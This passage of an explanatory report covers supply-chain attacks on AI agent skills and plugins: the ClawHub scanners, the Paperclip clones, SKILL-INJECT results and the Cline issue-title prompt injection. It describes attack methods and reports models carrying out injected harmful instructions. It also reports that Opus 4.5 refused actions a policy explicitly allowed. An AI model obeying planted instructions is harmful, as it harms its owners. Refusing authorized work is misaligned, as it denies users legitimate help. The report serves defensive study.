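ClawScan now receives results from three scanners. VirusTotal checks for known malware. OpenClaw's static analysis searches the text and code for dangerous patterns without running anything. NVIDIA's SkillSpector uses a language model and fixed rules to detect hidden instructions, excessive permissions and differences between a skill's stated purpose and its behavior. ClawScan combines these results with the skill's origin and moderation history, then rates the skill clean, suspicious or malicious. SkillSpector's warnings alone do not block a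 skill.

Each skill also comes with a Skill Card, which lists who published it, what it can do and what the scans found. ClawHub verifies this information instead of relying on the publisher's description.

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared the warnings from three scanners on 67,453 skills that were public on May 31. Of the skills that at least one scanner flagged, 81.9% were flagged by only one, and just 468 were flagged by all three. OpenClaw's maintainers had expected the scanners to flag mostly the same skills.

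| ClawScan verdict | Skills | Flagged by VirusTotal | Flagged by SkillSpector | Flagged by no scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

VirusTotal flagged most of the skills that ClawScan rated malicious, while SkillSpector flagged very few of them. SkillSpector flagged suspicious skills much more often, and the usual concern with those was excessive access or poor disclosure. ClawScan rated 50 skills malicious that no scanner had flagged, relying on other evidence such as the skill's origin.

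SkillSpector flagged almost half of all skills, so ClawHub could not have blocked every flagged skill without losing much of the marketplace. SkillSpector gave its maximum risk score of 100 to a skill that copied meeting notes to the user's computer, but ClawScan rated the skill clean because it disclosed what it did. ClawScan rated another skill, which controlled Roku televisions, suspicious even though a known OpenClaw maintainer had published it. That skill also accepted commands through channels that its description did not properly disclose.

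SkillSpector's warnings about data leaving the computer did little to distinguish clean skills from suspicious ones, appearing on about 3% of clean skills and 4% of suspicious ones. Its warnings about dangerous code execution distinguished them better, appearing on 0.7% and 5% respectively.

These figures show how often the scanners disagreed but not which was right. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced nearly all the verdicts, and the published data include no human labels to check them against. SkillSpector also uses a language model, so when it agrees with ClawScan, both may be making the same mistake. Koc and colleagues, who work for OpenClaw's foundation and NVIDIA, say the data are not an estimate of how common malicious skills are. The 206 malicious skills are 0.3% of the total, but this figure is not directly comparable with the percentages from February. By May, ClawHub had removed the early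 campaigns' skills or marked them as malicious, and its "malicious" category also covered tools for abusing other people's websites.

### Skills that passed the screening

Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, studied ClawHub between February and May 2026 and found five malicious skills that the marketplace had not blocked. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such skills, and its products now include Koi's, so Unit 42's findings and Koi's come from related companies.

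Three of the five skills delivered infostealers. Two posed as assistants for users of TradingView, a site for following financial markets, and used the same false prerequisite as ClawHavoc. One of the two had a "Pass" from ClawHub's automated audit. The third skill delivered Atomic Stealer. Another security company, JFrog, had publicly reported that skill in March, but ClawHub still offered it in mid-May, with a clean result from VirusTotal.

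The other two skills carried no conventional malware. Their publishers used the agents themselves to make money.

One skill offered advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges to people in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Its instructions required the agent to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website before answering any financial question, and to recommend those products using links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the advice every user received at any time by editing the list, without updating the skill.

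Comparison websites commonly use commission links, and an honest skill could use them openly. Here, though, the owner asked her own agent for advice and received recommendations that a stranger controlled. This fits the definition of hijacking, even though the agent stole no files and ran no malware.

The second skill had agents pool their owners' cryptocurrency in a wallet that the publisher controlled, supposedly to launch a new token. Once enough agents had joined, the publisher could buy tokens at the lowest price before giving the agents their share. The token then went on public sale, where outside buyers could mistake the agents' coordinated activity for genuine interest. If those buyers pushed up the price, the publisher could sell at a profit and leave them with the losses. Unit 42 calls this a pump-and-dump scheme but does not say how many agents were involved or how much money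 was lost.

A malware scanner would find little to flag in either skill, because a legitimate financial skill might also fetch a product list or send a cryptocurrency payment. To recognize the fraud, a reviewer would need to know who profits from the arrangement and whether users know about it.

OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. The cases show that malicious skills could pass the screening, but not how often, because Unit 42 does not say how many skills it examined. All five predate SkillSpector's addition to the process, so they do not show how well the current system works.

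ClawHub has kept its open publishing model. As of late November 2026, OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* describes daily checks for abusive publishers, who can be automatically warned and later banned. Moderators can also hide a publisher's new skills until someone has reviewed them. Users see an audit label on each skill, such as "Pass", "Review" or "Malicious", and OpenClaw tells them that a "Pass" does not replace their own judgment.

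### Cloned skills and 1.7 million installs

Similar attacks have reached other marketplaces. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, from August 2026, describes a campaign on skills.sh, a registry owned by the cloud company Vercel. The attacker copied Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and published its skills under a nearly identical name. The copies were harmless when they appeared on July 5. On July 11, the attacker added setup instructions that told agents to download and run an infostealer, which searched for passwords and keys in more than 100 places.

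The skills were trending on the site that day, and they stayed up for another three weeks. The same attacker published two malicious packages on PyPI, the main public registry for Python code. Defenders spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour. PyPI is an older registry that security researchers already watch closely, which may explain part of the difference.

As of August 2, the install counters for all the malicious skills in the family added up to more than 1.7 million, according to Zenity Labs. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* gave this total in its headline as 1.7 million downloads. The total is not a count of victims, because the counters did not track unique users, and someone who installed six of the skills could have added six to it.

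Several of the skills had counters close to 300,000. If most people installed the whole family together, the number of separate installations would be nearer to 300,000 than to 1.7 million. Even 300,000 could be too high, since one person might install the skills more than once or on several computers.

Some of the installs also happened while the skills were still clean, but this has little effect on the total because six leading skills together showed only 46,600 installs on the day the attacker changed them. More importantly, installing a skill did not necessarily run the malware. In the main version of the attack, the agent opened the malicious setup file only if it needed to install or start Paperclip. Zenity Labs does not know how many people lost data.

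Zenity Labs found the malicious skills by running large numbers of skills in a contained environment and recording what they did. Koc and colleagues consider this the most accurate way to judge a skill, but also expensive and difficult to do for a whole marketplace. Zenity has a commercial interest in the method and launched a free scanning service based on it when it announced the findings (Zenity, 2026).

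Vercel and GitHub removed the skills and the code behind them within 12 hours of Zenity Labs' report, but copies already installed stayed on users' computers. Those users have to delete the skills themselves, and Zenity Labs advises them to replace any credentials the agent could reach unless they can rule out that the malware ran.

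## How common malicious skills are and how often agents follow them

Most of the ClawHub counts describe one marketplace during an attack. Researchers have also scanned larger collections of skills. In the two best-known results, one team classed 26.1% of skills as vulnerable, and another confirmed 0.16% as malicious. The figures differ mostly because the teams were looking for different things. On either figure, some malicious skills reach users, so the risk also depends on how many of them scanners catch and how often agents follow the ones scanners miss.

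### Two scans of the same registries

Both teams, which shared several members, scanned skills.rest and skillsmp.com. These registries list skills from public GitHub repositories without first checking their security.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, collected 42,447 skills in December 2025, about two months after Claude Code introduced skills. They removed duplicates, near-empty skills, skills not in English and 7,353 skills whose repositories had disappeared, which left 31,132. Some of the repositories may have disappeared because their skills were found to be malicious, so the scan may understate how common malicious skills are.

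A skill counted as vulnerable if it contained any of 14 risky patterns. The definition covered deliberate attacks, mistakes that an attacker could exploit, and code that could do harm even if its author meant none. A rule-based scanner and a set of language-model filters picked out 12,847 candidates. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet then assessed each candidate and classified 8,126 as vulnerable, or 26.1% of all the skills studied.

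Nearly half of these had only minor problems, such as not specifying the exact version of a package they depend on. But 5.2% of all skills had a high-severity pattern, which Liu, Wang and colleagues describe as strongly suggesting malicious intent. The 5.2% figure probably overstates the number of attacks. The team assigned a severity to each pattern in advance, and the high-severity patterns include downloading and running a script, which some honest installers also do. When the researchers read the 87 riskiest skills themselves, they found clear signs of malice in only 23.

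Two researchers also labeled 200 skills by hand to check the method. Of the skills it flagged, 86.7% were vulnerable according to the labels, and it found 82.5% of all those labeled vulnerable. But the labels recorded whether a skill was risky, not what its author intended. The method flagged 67.4% of security-testing skills, and most of those the researchers reviewed looked like legitimate tools, which need access to passwords and system files to work.

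In the scan, 40.6% of skills that came with scripts were vulnerable, compared with 24.2% of skills with instructions only. Skills that had changed in the last 90 days did about as badly as those that hadn't, so owners can't take a recent update as a sign of safety.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, applied a narrower test to 98,380 skills they collected in January 2026. They counted a skill as malicious only if it performed acts such as stealing credentials, sending out data without permission or manipulating the agent, and if the way it was written pointed to intentional abuse.

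An automated search for suspicious patterns narrowed the collection to 4,287 candidates. The researchers ran each one in an isolated container with fake passwords and keys, and recorded what it did for up to 60 seconds. 762 candidates did something suspicious. Two researchers independently examined them and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection. Most of the rest were harmless tools with security functions. The registries later removed all 157 malicious skills.

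One publisher made 85 of the 157 malicious skills, each imitating a different brand. Most were built to steal data, while a smaller group overrode the agent's instructions. One of this smaller group, an email skill, sent the attacker a copy of every message without telling the owner.

### What the true rate might be

The 0.16% figure is a lower bound. Liu, Chen and colleagues reviewed 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed and found that about 1.9% were attacks that unfolded over several sessions. If the same share holds for the other unconfirmed candidates, there were roughly 80 more malicious skills, which would raise the rate to 0.24%.

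A much larger group, 93.2% of the sample, contained code that needed a trigger to run, and the trigger did not occur within 60 seconds. If all of that code were malicious, the true rate of malicious skills would be about 4%. That seems unlikely, because most of the skills that acted suspiciously turned out to be harmless. Nobody ran the 94,093 skills that matched no suspicious pattern, so the scan provides little evidence about unfamiliar attacks.

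Two other studies confirmed their findings by hand. *MalSkills* (2026) ran its detector on skills from seven registries and confirmed 400 as malicious. The collection is called Wild-Skills-150K, and if the name reflects its size, the rate was about 0.27%. The security company Snyk's *Technical Report* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills on ClawHub. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of skills Snyk scanned as 3,984, which makes the rate 1.9%. Snyk counted each republished copy separately, which raises the total, but it did not have time to review everything its scanner flagged, which may lower it.

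Even 1.9% is well below the 8% to 20% that security companies reported for ClawHub during and just after ClawHavoc, though those companies often did less checking. A user's risk therefore depends heavily on which marketplace she uses and when.

All of these figures also describe skills only as they were when scanned. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026) points out that earlier studies mainly treat skills as fixed, although publishers keep changing them. For example, the Paperclip copies on skills.sh were harmless for their first six days, so a scan in early July would have passed them.

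### How well scanners find malicious skills

Researchers need known malicious skills to test a scanner, but the examples they have are too alike. Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that two accounts had published 81% of them. In 86.3% of cases the attack relied on a false prerequisite, as in ClawHavoc, so a scanner could do well on this set by recognizing that one trick.

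The researchers therefore had a language model generate a wider range of malicious skills and kept only those that passed a test run. OpenCode, an open-source programming agent, loaded each skill in a container that recorded the files, programs and network connections involved. A skill passed if the recording showed the expected harmful effect, or if a second language model reported at least 70% confidence that the effect had occurred. Of 3,757 generated skills, 3,214 passed.

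This is stronger evidence than a label alone, but it is weaker for attacks that consist only of written instructions. Those attacks leave no trace in the system's records, so the result rested mainly on the agent's replies. A skill of this kind could count as "runtime-verified" even if the agent recognized the attack and refused, so the term means only that the agent reacted to a harmful instruction.

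Guo and colleagues then tested nine scanning tools, some in more than one mode, on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 of the most downloaded skills on ClawHub, which they treated as harmless. Sentry Skill Scanner, running with a language model, did best overall. It caught 98.4% of the malicious skills but also flagged 937 (23.4%) of the harmless ones. VirusTotal raised four false alarms but caught only 21.6% of the malicious skills.

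Scanners that use language models raise more false alarms because legitimate skills often take the same steps as malicious ones. Most are also worse at detecting attacks carried out through written instructions than through code. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, for example, caught 99.2% of code attacks but only 74.8% of instruction attacks.

VirusTotal's score depends heavily on the test set. It caught 87.9% of the 703 skills from real attacks, because most of them delivered conventional malware. That rate better indicates how well it would detect campaigns like ClawHavoc, while its 21.6% score is closer to what to expect if attackers change their methods.

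VirusTotal's four false alarms probably understate how often it flags harmless skills. All 4,000 harmless skills in the test had already passed ClawHub's screening, which includes VirusTotal, so the skills it was most likely to flag were less likely to be included. The other scanners may have raised fewer false alarms than reported, because some of the skills they flagged could be malicious ones that ClawHub's screening missed.

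### What happens when malicious skills are rare

About half of the skills in MalSkillBench are malicious. The share in a real registry is far smaller, so a warning there is more likely to be a false alarm, even if the scanner is equally accurate.

Suppose a registry holds 100,000 skills and 1% of them are malicious. That rate is higher than the large scans found but lower than Snyk found on ClawHub. If Sentry's scanner performed exactly as it did in MalSkillBench, it would catch 984 of the 1,000 malicious skills, but it would also flag 23.4% of the 99,000 harmless ones, or about 23,190. Only about 1 in 25 of its roughly 24,170 warnings would be correct.

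The share of the scanner's warnings that are correct is *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of skills that are malicious, *r* is the share of malicious skills that the scanner catches, and *f* is the share of harmless skills that it flags. When *p* is small enough, most warnings are false alarms.

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught, of 1,000 | Harmless skills flagged, of 99,000 | Warnings that are correct |
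|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, with language model | 984 | about 23,190 | 4% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 866 | about 15,350 | 5% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 287 | about 2,030 | 12% |
| VirusTotal | 216 | about 100 | 69% |

If the registry blocked every skill that Sentry's scanner flagged, it would lose nearly a quarter of its harmless skills. Reviewing them by hand would take about 6,000 to 12,000 hours, assuming 24,170 reviews at the 15 to 30 minutes each that researchers needed to label skills for the December scan. VirusTotal would produce few enough warnings to review, but it would miss 784 malicious skills.

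The rarer malicious skills are, the smaller the share of a scanner's warnings that are correct. If 0.16% of skills are malicious, the share that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed, about 1 in 150 of the Sentry scanner's warnings would be correct. If 1% were malicious, the scanner would have to flag fewer than 1% of harmless skills for most of its warnings to be correct.

Some detectors may already manage this. The detector in *MalSkills* flagged only 620 skills in a large collection, and reviewers confirmed that 400 of them (about 65%) were malicious. But the reviewers examined only flagged skills, so the result doesn't show how many malicious skills the detector missed. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reports that a formal checker raised no false alarms on 270 harmless skills, but that sample is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of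 about 1%.

A scanner with many false alarms can still be useful as a first step. Liu, Chen and colleagues started with a search whose results were mostly false alarms, then ran the flagged skills and reviewed the few hundred that behaved suspiciously. A registry could do the same, but it would have to repeat the work whenever a publisher changed a skill.

### How often agents follow a harmful skill

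Even after a malicious skill is installed, the agent may refuse to follow it. *SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding instructions to 23 otherwise legitimate skills and giving agents ordinary tasks that used them. The tests covered OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, each with several models, in isolated containers. A separate language model then checked the commands and files to see whether the agent had carried out the added instruction.

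Some of the instructions were obviously harmful, such as deleting the user's files or encrypting them for ransom. Others were ambiguous, such as uploading a copy of each edited document to a backup server that might belong to the user's company or to an attacker. The researchers tested the ambiguous instructions with no guidance, with a company policy that allowed the action, and with a policy that forbade it.

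| Model | Obviously harmful | Ambiguous, no guidance | Ambiguous, forbidden by policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 57.6% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 67.6% | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 32.4% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 59.7% | 25.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 46.0% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 30.2% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 26.6% | 7.2% |
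| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.6% | 2.9% |

The percentages show how often each model carried out the added instruction. The last column is the clearest evidence of failure on ambiguous instructions, because the agent took the action despite a rule against it. The middle column is harder to interpret, since an agent without guidance could reasonably assume the user wanted the backup.

Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rates, but it completed only 64.8% of users' tasks in the test without guidance, compared with 96.1% for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Some of its apparent resistance may come from following skills less well in general.

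Even when the policy allowed the action, Opus 4.5 carried out the instruction only 1.4% of the time, and it sometimes described the policy itself as part of an attack. This caution would protect a user from a forged policy but would also stop the model from doing authorized work.

Agents were also more likely to carry out a harmful step when it was in one of the skill's scripts, often because they ran the script without reading it. A single test understates the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. When Schmotz and colleagues tried five variations of each obviously harmful instruction, two thirds of the instructions worked on Sonnet 4.5 at least once.

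Models did better when they were asked only to review a skill. Opus 4.5 recommended 97.1% of the clean skills and only 4.4% of those with added instructions. But if 1% of a registry's skills were malicious, about three quarters of the model's warnings would be wrong at those error rates.

### Newer models

Developers have since replaced these models with ones that resist prompt injection much better in the tests their developers publish. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports results from the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's July 2026 report on its tests of the model. No attack succeeded against the browser agent in any of 129 scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

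Much of this protection may depend on the software around the model. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Anthropic's browser agent with Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without additional safeguards and 0.5% with them. Someone who uses the same model through another company's agent may not get those safeguards.

Developers also test different things, so their models are hard to compare. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 covers only known prompt injection attacks that come through connectors, which link the model to outside services.

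Good results on web pages may not carry over to skills. A browser agent can treat a web page as information and ignore any instructions in it, but an agent has to follow a skill's instructions for the skill to be useful, so it must work out which ones are harmful. Opus 4.5's results have varied between tests. A single strong attack in an earlier Gray Swan test succeeded against it 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. In Skill-Inject, it carried out 15.9% of the obviously harmful instructions. The attacks were different, so the rates are not directly comparable, but the lower one would have been a poor guide to the model's behavior with skills.

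The July 2026 test of Claude Code, in which all 720 attempts failed, is more encouraging because it involved a programming agent. But a skill in a public marketplace can reach many agents at once. If 10,000 people used a malicious skill and their agents followed it 1% of the time, it would hijack about 100 agents.

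## Cline, February 2026: a coding agent's release that installed another agent

Users who avoid unfamiliar skills can still receive unwanted software in an update to a program they already trust. On February 17, 2026, someone published an unauthorized version of Cline, an open-source programming agent, on npm. It also installed OpenClaw without telling the user. Whoever published it used a token that Cline's team thought it had revoked eight days earlier.

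The attack involved two agents besides Cline. The attacker probably got in through one, an AI helper in Cline's build system (the automated jobs that test and release its code). The compromised release then installed the other, OpenClaw.

### A helper with shell access

On December 21, 2025, Cline's developers added an automated job to their public GitHub repository in which Claude read each new bug report, called an issue, and wrote a first response. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that any GitHub user could start the job by opening an issue, and that Claude could run shell commands while it worked. A stranger could therefore put an instruction in an issue's title and have Claude carry it out on the temporary machine that ran the job.

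The job could read the code and write on issues, but it could not change the code or publish anything. However, it shared stored build files with the job that released a test version of Cline every night and held the publishing tokens. An attacker who controlled the helper could tamper with those files and wait for the release job to use them. The tokens for test versions also worked for ordinary releases.

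Adnan Khan, who had also warned of the Nx flaw, found this weakness in late December. In *Clinejection* (2026), Khan reports that Claude Opus 4.5 followed his planted instruction in every test on a copy of the project, but he does not say how many tests he ran. The instruction looked like a routine setup step, like Willison's example of a package that needs a helper program.

### Five messages to Cline

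Khan reported the weakness through GitHub's private reporting channel on January 1 and emailed Cline's security address the same day. He wrote to one of Cline's developers on January 8, sent the chief executive a direct message on January 18 and emailed the company again on February 7. His only reply was a ticket number, sent in response to the last email. He published his findings on February 9, and Cline removed the job within 30 minutes.

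By then someone else had attacked Cline. Michael Bargury's *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) dates the attack to January 28, 12 days before Khan's post. Bargury recovered a deleted issue from an archive of public GitHub activity and found that its title copied Khan's tests. Khan had run those tests in a public copy of the repository, and Bargury thinks the attacker found that copy by watching Khan's GitHub activity. Khan noticed suspicious failures in the nightly release job between January 31 and February 3.

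Khan's post therefore did not set off the attack, although the attacker probably learned the method from his public tests. Cline had received his report almost four weeks before January 28, and once the team acted, it removed the job within minutes.

It is less certain who published the February release. Bargury attributes it with high confidence to the account behind the January attack. But the release came from Cline's own npm account, so the attribution relies on the sequence of events and the stolen token. Khan only presumes it was the same person, and The Hacker News (2026) reported that the attacker's identity and aims were unclear.

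### The wrong token

Cline began replacing its publishing tokens on February 9. It replaced those for the two marketplaces that carry its editor extension, but on npm the team deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. The team then checked npm's management page for the organization, which did not list the exposed token and showed no active ones.

The next day, someone wrote to Khan anonymously, claiming to hold working credentials for npm and for Open VSX, one of the two extension marketplaces. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied on February 11 that it had revoked every earlier token and that an audit had found no unauthorized releases. The audit could not show whether the token still worked, which Cline could have checked by testing it.

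After the unauthorized release, Cline told Khan that he had been right and that it should have investigated his warning more carefully. Unlike the many victims of the Nx attack who did not know their tokens had leaked, Cline's team knew and acted the same day, but it left the token active.

The claim about Open VSX remains unconfirmed. Cline maintains that it replaced its Open VSX token on February 9, and its later audit found no unauthorized versions of the extension. Cline had recently announced five million installs, and many users had the extension set to update automatically, so a malicious version could have done far more damage than the npm release.

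### About 4,000 downloads in eight hours

The unauthorized version appeared at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17. Its only functional change was a script that installed the latest OpenClaw. Cline compared the files with the previous release and found the program itself identical, so a user would have had no reason to notice a difference.

StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the release 14 minutes later. Likhith (2026) explains in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* that someone published it manually from a user account instead of through Cline's usual automated process, and that it lacked a provenance attestation. Cline did not publish a clean version until 11:23 a.m., and it marked the compromised one as deprecated seven minutes later. Deprecation warns users against a version but does not delete it, and Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs could still download the files when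 he wrote *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (2026).

The widely repeated figure of about 4,000 downloads comes from StepSecurity. Likhith does not explain how it was counted, but the number is plausible. Plate gives 418,545 npm downloads of Cline between January 19 and February 17, which averages about 14,000 a day, or 4,650 in eight hours. His total covers all versions, so a slightly lower number for one version is to be expected. But both figures probably come from npm's download counter, so any error in it would affect both.

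The number of affected computers is unknown but probably below 4,000, because automated build systems can download the same package many times and security companies download new releases to inspect them. Some headlines counted each download as a compromised computer, including LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), which took its title from a post on the grith.ai blog. Microsoft's threat intelligence team saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to The Hacker News. This suggests that the script worked on some computers, but Microsoft gave no number.

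### Was OpenClaw a harmless payload?

Cline called the software the attack delivered "benign" and said that OpenClaw did not pose a security risk. Plate also rated the impact as low. The script installed OpenClaw but did not start its background service, and he saw no need for affected users to replace their credentials. He said the attack had "more the character of a prank". LWN readers pointed out that OpenClaw does nothing until someone connects it to a model, and wondered why an attacker who could have installed anything would choose it.

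Bargury thinks the attacker was probably demonstrating a weakness. The day before attacking Cline, the same account tried a different technique on a test repository belonging to the software company New Relic, which Bargury says had invited such attempts.

Likhith calls OpenClaw a particularly dangerous payload because it can run commands, read credentials and keep running after a restart. A working OpenClaw can do these things, but the script installed OpenClaw without setting it up. He also cites a serious flaw in older versions, but the script installed the latest one.

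Two days after the incident, Microsoft (2026) advised treating OpenClaw as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials" and keeping it off ordinary workstations. That advice undercuts Cline's general statement that OpenClaw poses no security risk. But Microsoft was concerned about what OpenClaw does once it is running, with accounts to use and untrusted text to read. An idle copy has neither, so installing it added little risk unless someone later set it up.

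David Shipley of Beauceron Security made a different objection. The company's *Compromised npm package silently installs OpenClaw on developer machines* quotes him as saying the attacker had "effectively turned OpenClaw into malware" that security software would not stop. He thought companies that sell such software would have to treat OpenClaw as unwanted or malicious. That would cause trouble for people who installed it on purpose, because the program's files, like those of a skill on ClawHub, do not show what the owner agreed to.

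OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026) lists the Cline release as malicious code, although the advisory text in the same entry describes OpenClaw, the agent it installed, as legitimate and non-malicious. These labels are compatible because a release that secretly installs a legitimate program still does something its users did not allow.

Cline's view fairly describes the harm done but understates how serious the breach was. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that the same script could have delivered a credential-stealing program to everyone who installed the update. Bargury objected to the advisory's low severity rating for much the same reason.

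### Agents inside other build systems

Many other projects give agents similar jobs. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) reports a scan of 13,392 automated jobs that used agents, from 10,792 repositories. Researchers confirmed 496 of the scanner's 519 warnings as weaknesses that an outsider could exploit under the study's assumptions, or about one for every 27 jobs. The other 23 warnings were false alarms, but this low rate does not show how many weaknesses the scanner missed. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) reports that researchers also found such weaknesses in Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's own repositories.

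Removing shell access does not always make these jobs safe. In June, Microsoft (2026) described a flaw in Anthropic's tool for running Claude Code in GitHub jobs. The tool isolated shell commands from the job's keys but not file reads, so a hijacked agent could read a key without using the shell. Anthropic had fixed the flaw on May 5, six days after Microsoft reported it.

Microsoft recommends an "Agents Rule of Two", under which an agent in a build system that reads untrusted input and can reach secrets should not also be able to change anything or communicate with the outside. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but Microsoft added the restriction on making changes. Cline's helper broke this rule. Still, a reviewer who looked only at the helper's listed permissions could have underestimated the danger, because an attacker could reach the publishing tokens through files the helper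 shared with another job.

GitHub has built similar limits into its own system for running agents. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) assumes that agents "cannot be trusted by default", especially when they read untrusted input. Agents can only read by default. InfoQ (2026) reports that any change must go through a controlled channel, such as a proposed edit that someone can review, and that the system keeps secrets away from the agent. These limits slow the agent down, but a bug report can usually wait until a person has checked the agent's answer.

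### What Cline changed

Cline removed its AI helpers for GitHub issues. It concluded that giving a model shell access while it reads untrusted text was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". Its main changes address different stages of the attack.

| Change | What it would have done in this case |
|---|---|
| Future automation may only read, with no shell access | Prevented a stranger's issue from running commands |
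| Jobs that hold publishing credentials no longer use shared build files | Kept a hijacked helper away from the release job |
| npm releases use only short-lived credentials | Made the stolen token useless by February 17 |
| Staff test that a revoked credential no longer works | Revealed the active token on February 9 |

Cline already had part of the third protection. Registry records published by Plate show that it used trusted publishing, which relies on short-lived credentials, for other versions of the package. npm's documentation strongly recommends also turning off publishing with older, long-lived tokens. Cline had not done this, and trusted publishing gave no protection while those tokens still worked.

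As with Nx, short-lived credentials might not stop an attacker who can run code inside the release job, so the job also needs protection from tampered files. Khan recommended publishing test versions under a separate package name, with credentials that cannot release the main product. Cline's published list of changes does not include this. The company also said it was setting deadlines for answering security reports and arranging outside audits of its build system.

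Users could have protected themselves by waiting to install the new version. StepSecurity sells a check that by default blocks package versions less than two days old, which would have blocked this release. Plate suggests looking for missing provenance attestations, but he considers this practical only for packages that a developer installs directly. Those packages can bring in hundreds of others, so npm and similar tools would have to check them automatically.

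### Amazon Q, July 2025

Seven months earlier, an attacker had tampered with another coding agent, Amazon Q. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the compromise to a GitHub token in the build system that had broader access than it needed. The attacker used the token to add malicious code to the extension's public repository, and Amazon's release process automatically included the code in version 1.84.0.

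The code was meant to delete users' files and cloud resources, according to Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised* (2025). AWS found that a syntax error had stopped the code from running, so it changed nothing on customers' computers or in their cloud accounts. AWS replaced the credentials, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released a clean one, 1.85.0. It also told customers to remove any copies of 1.84.0.

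BeyondMachines reports that the attacker contacted the news site 404 Media to expose what they called Amazon's "AI security theater". Whatever the motive, the attacker put destructive code into an official release, and customers escaped harm because of a programming mistake. The unauthorized Cline release skipped the project's normal publishing process, which left signs that StepSecurity could detect. The Amazon Q code went out through the official process, so checking the release's origin would not have exposed it. Someone would have had to review the code itself before release.

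## Plugins and extensions altered after approval

Reviewing an add-on's code protects users only if they run the version that was reviewed. In three cases from 2025 and 2026, users may have run different code. The developer of postmark-mcp, an email tool for agents, made it malicious in an update. A flaw known as Plugin4Shell let an attacker replace a plugin even when a marketplace had pinned it to a reviewed version. An attacker also planted a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the marketplace of Cursor, an AI code editor.

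### An email tool that began copying mail

Companies use Postmark to send emails, such as receipts and password resets, from their software. The npm package postmark-mcp was an MCP server that let an agent send email through Postmark. Postmark had not published the package, although the package had the same name as one of Postmark's own projects.

The package's first 15 versions worked as described. In September 2025, the security company Koi found that version 1.0.16 had one extra line of code, which sent a blind copy of every email to the package's author. Koi put the package's downloads at about 1,500 a week.

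The agent had little chance of noticing. To send an email through an MCP server, the model supplies the recipient, subject and text, and the server sends the message. The malicious version added the extra recipient after the model had made its request. An approval prompt would therefore have shown the owner only the intended recipient, and even a model that resisted prompt injection perfectly would still have sent the email.

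Least privilege would not have helped much either. An email tool needs permission to send email, and the malicious version used that permission to send its copies. The copies went out through Postmark, so limiting the server's network connections to Postmark would not have blocked them.

Owners who had pinned the package to version 1.0.15 would have kept the harmless code, while those with automatic updates received the new version without being asked. The author later deleted the package from npm, but this did not remove copies already installed.

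### Plugin4Shell: pins that the agents did not check

Many plugin marketplaces list code stored in other people's repositories. After reviewing a plugin, a marketplace can pin it to a commit, a saved state of the repository. Git, the system that stores the code, computes each commit's identifier from its contents and history, so changing the code also changes the identifier. A commit identifier is therefore a stronger pin than a version number, which a publisher can attach to any file. But the pin works only if the agent checks that the code it received matches the identifier.

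In September 2026, the security company AIR announced that four of the most widely used coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI) lacked this check. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* explains that the agents requested the pinned commit but did not confirm that they had received it. An attacker who controlled a plugin's repository could make the request return different code. The marketplace would still list the reviewed commit, and the agent would install the replacement without the owner clicking anything.

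An attacker had to control a plugin's repository to exploit the flaw, but there are several ways to get that control. A maintainer can turn malicious, as the developer of postmark-mcp did, or malware can steal a maintainer's access token, as it did from many developers in the Nx attack. In earlier research, AIR reported that 925 skills were hijacked through takeovers of their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents.

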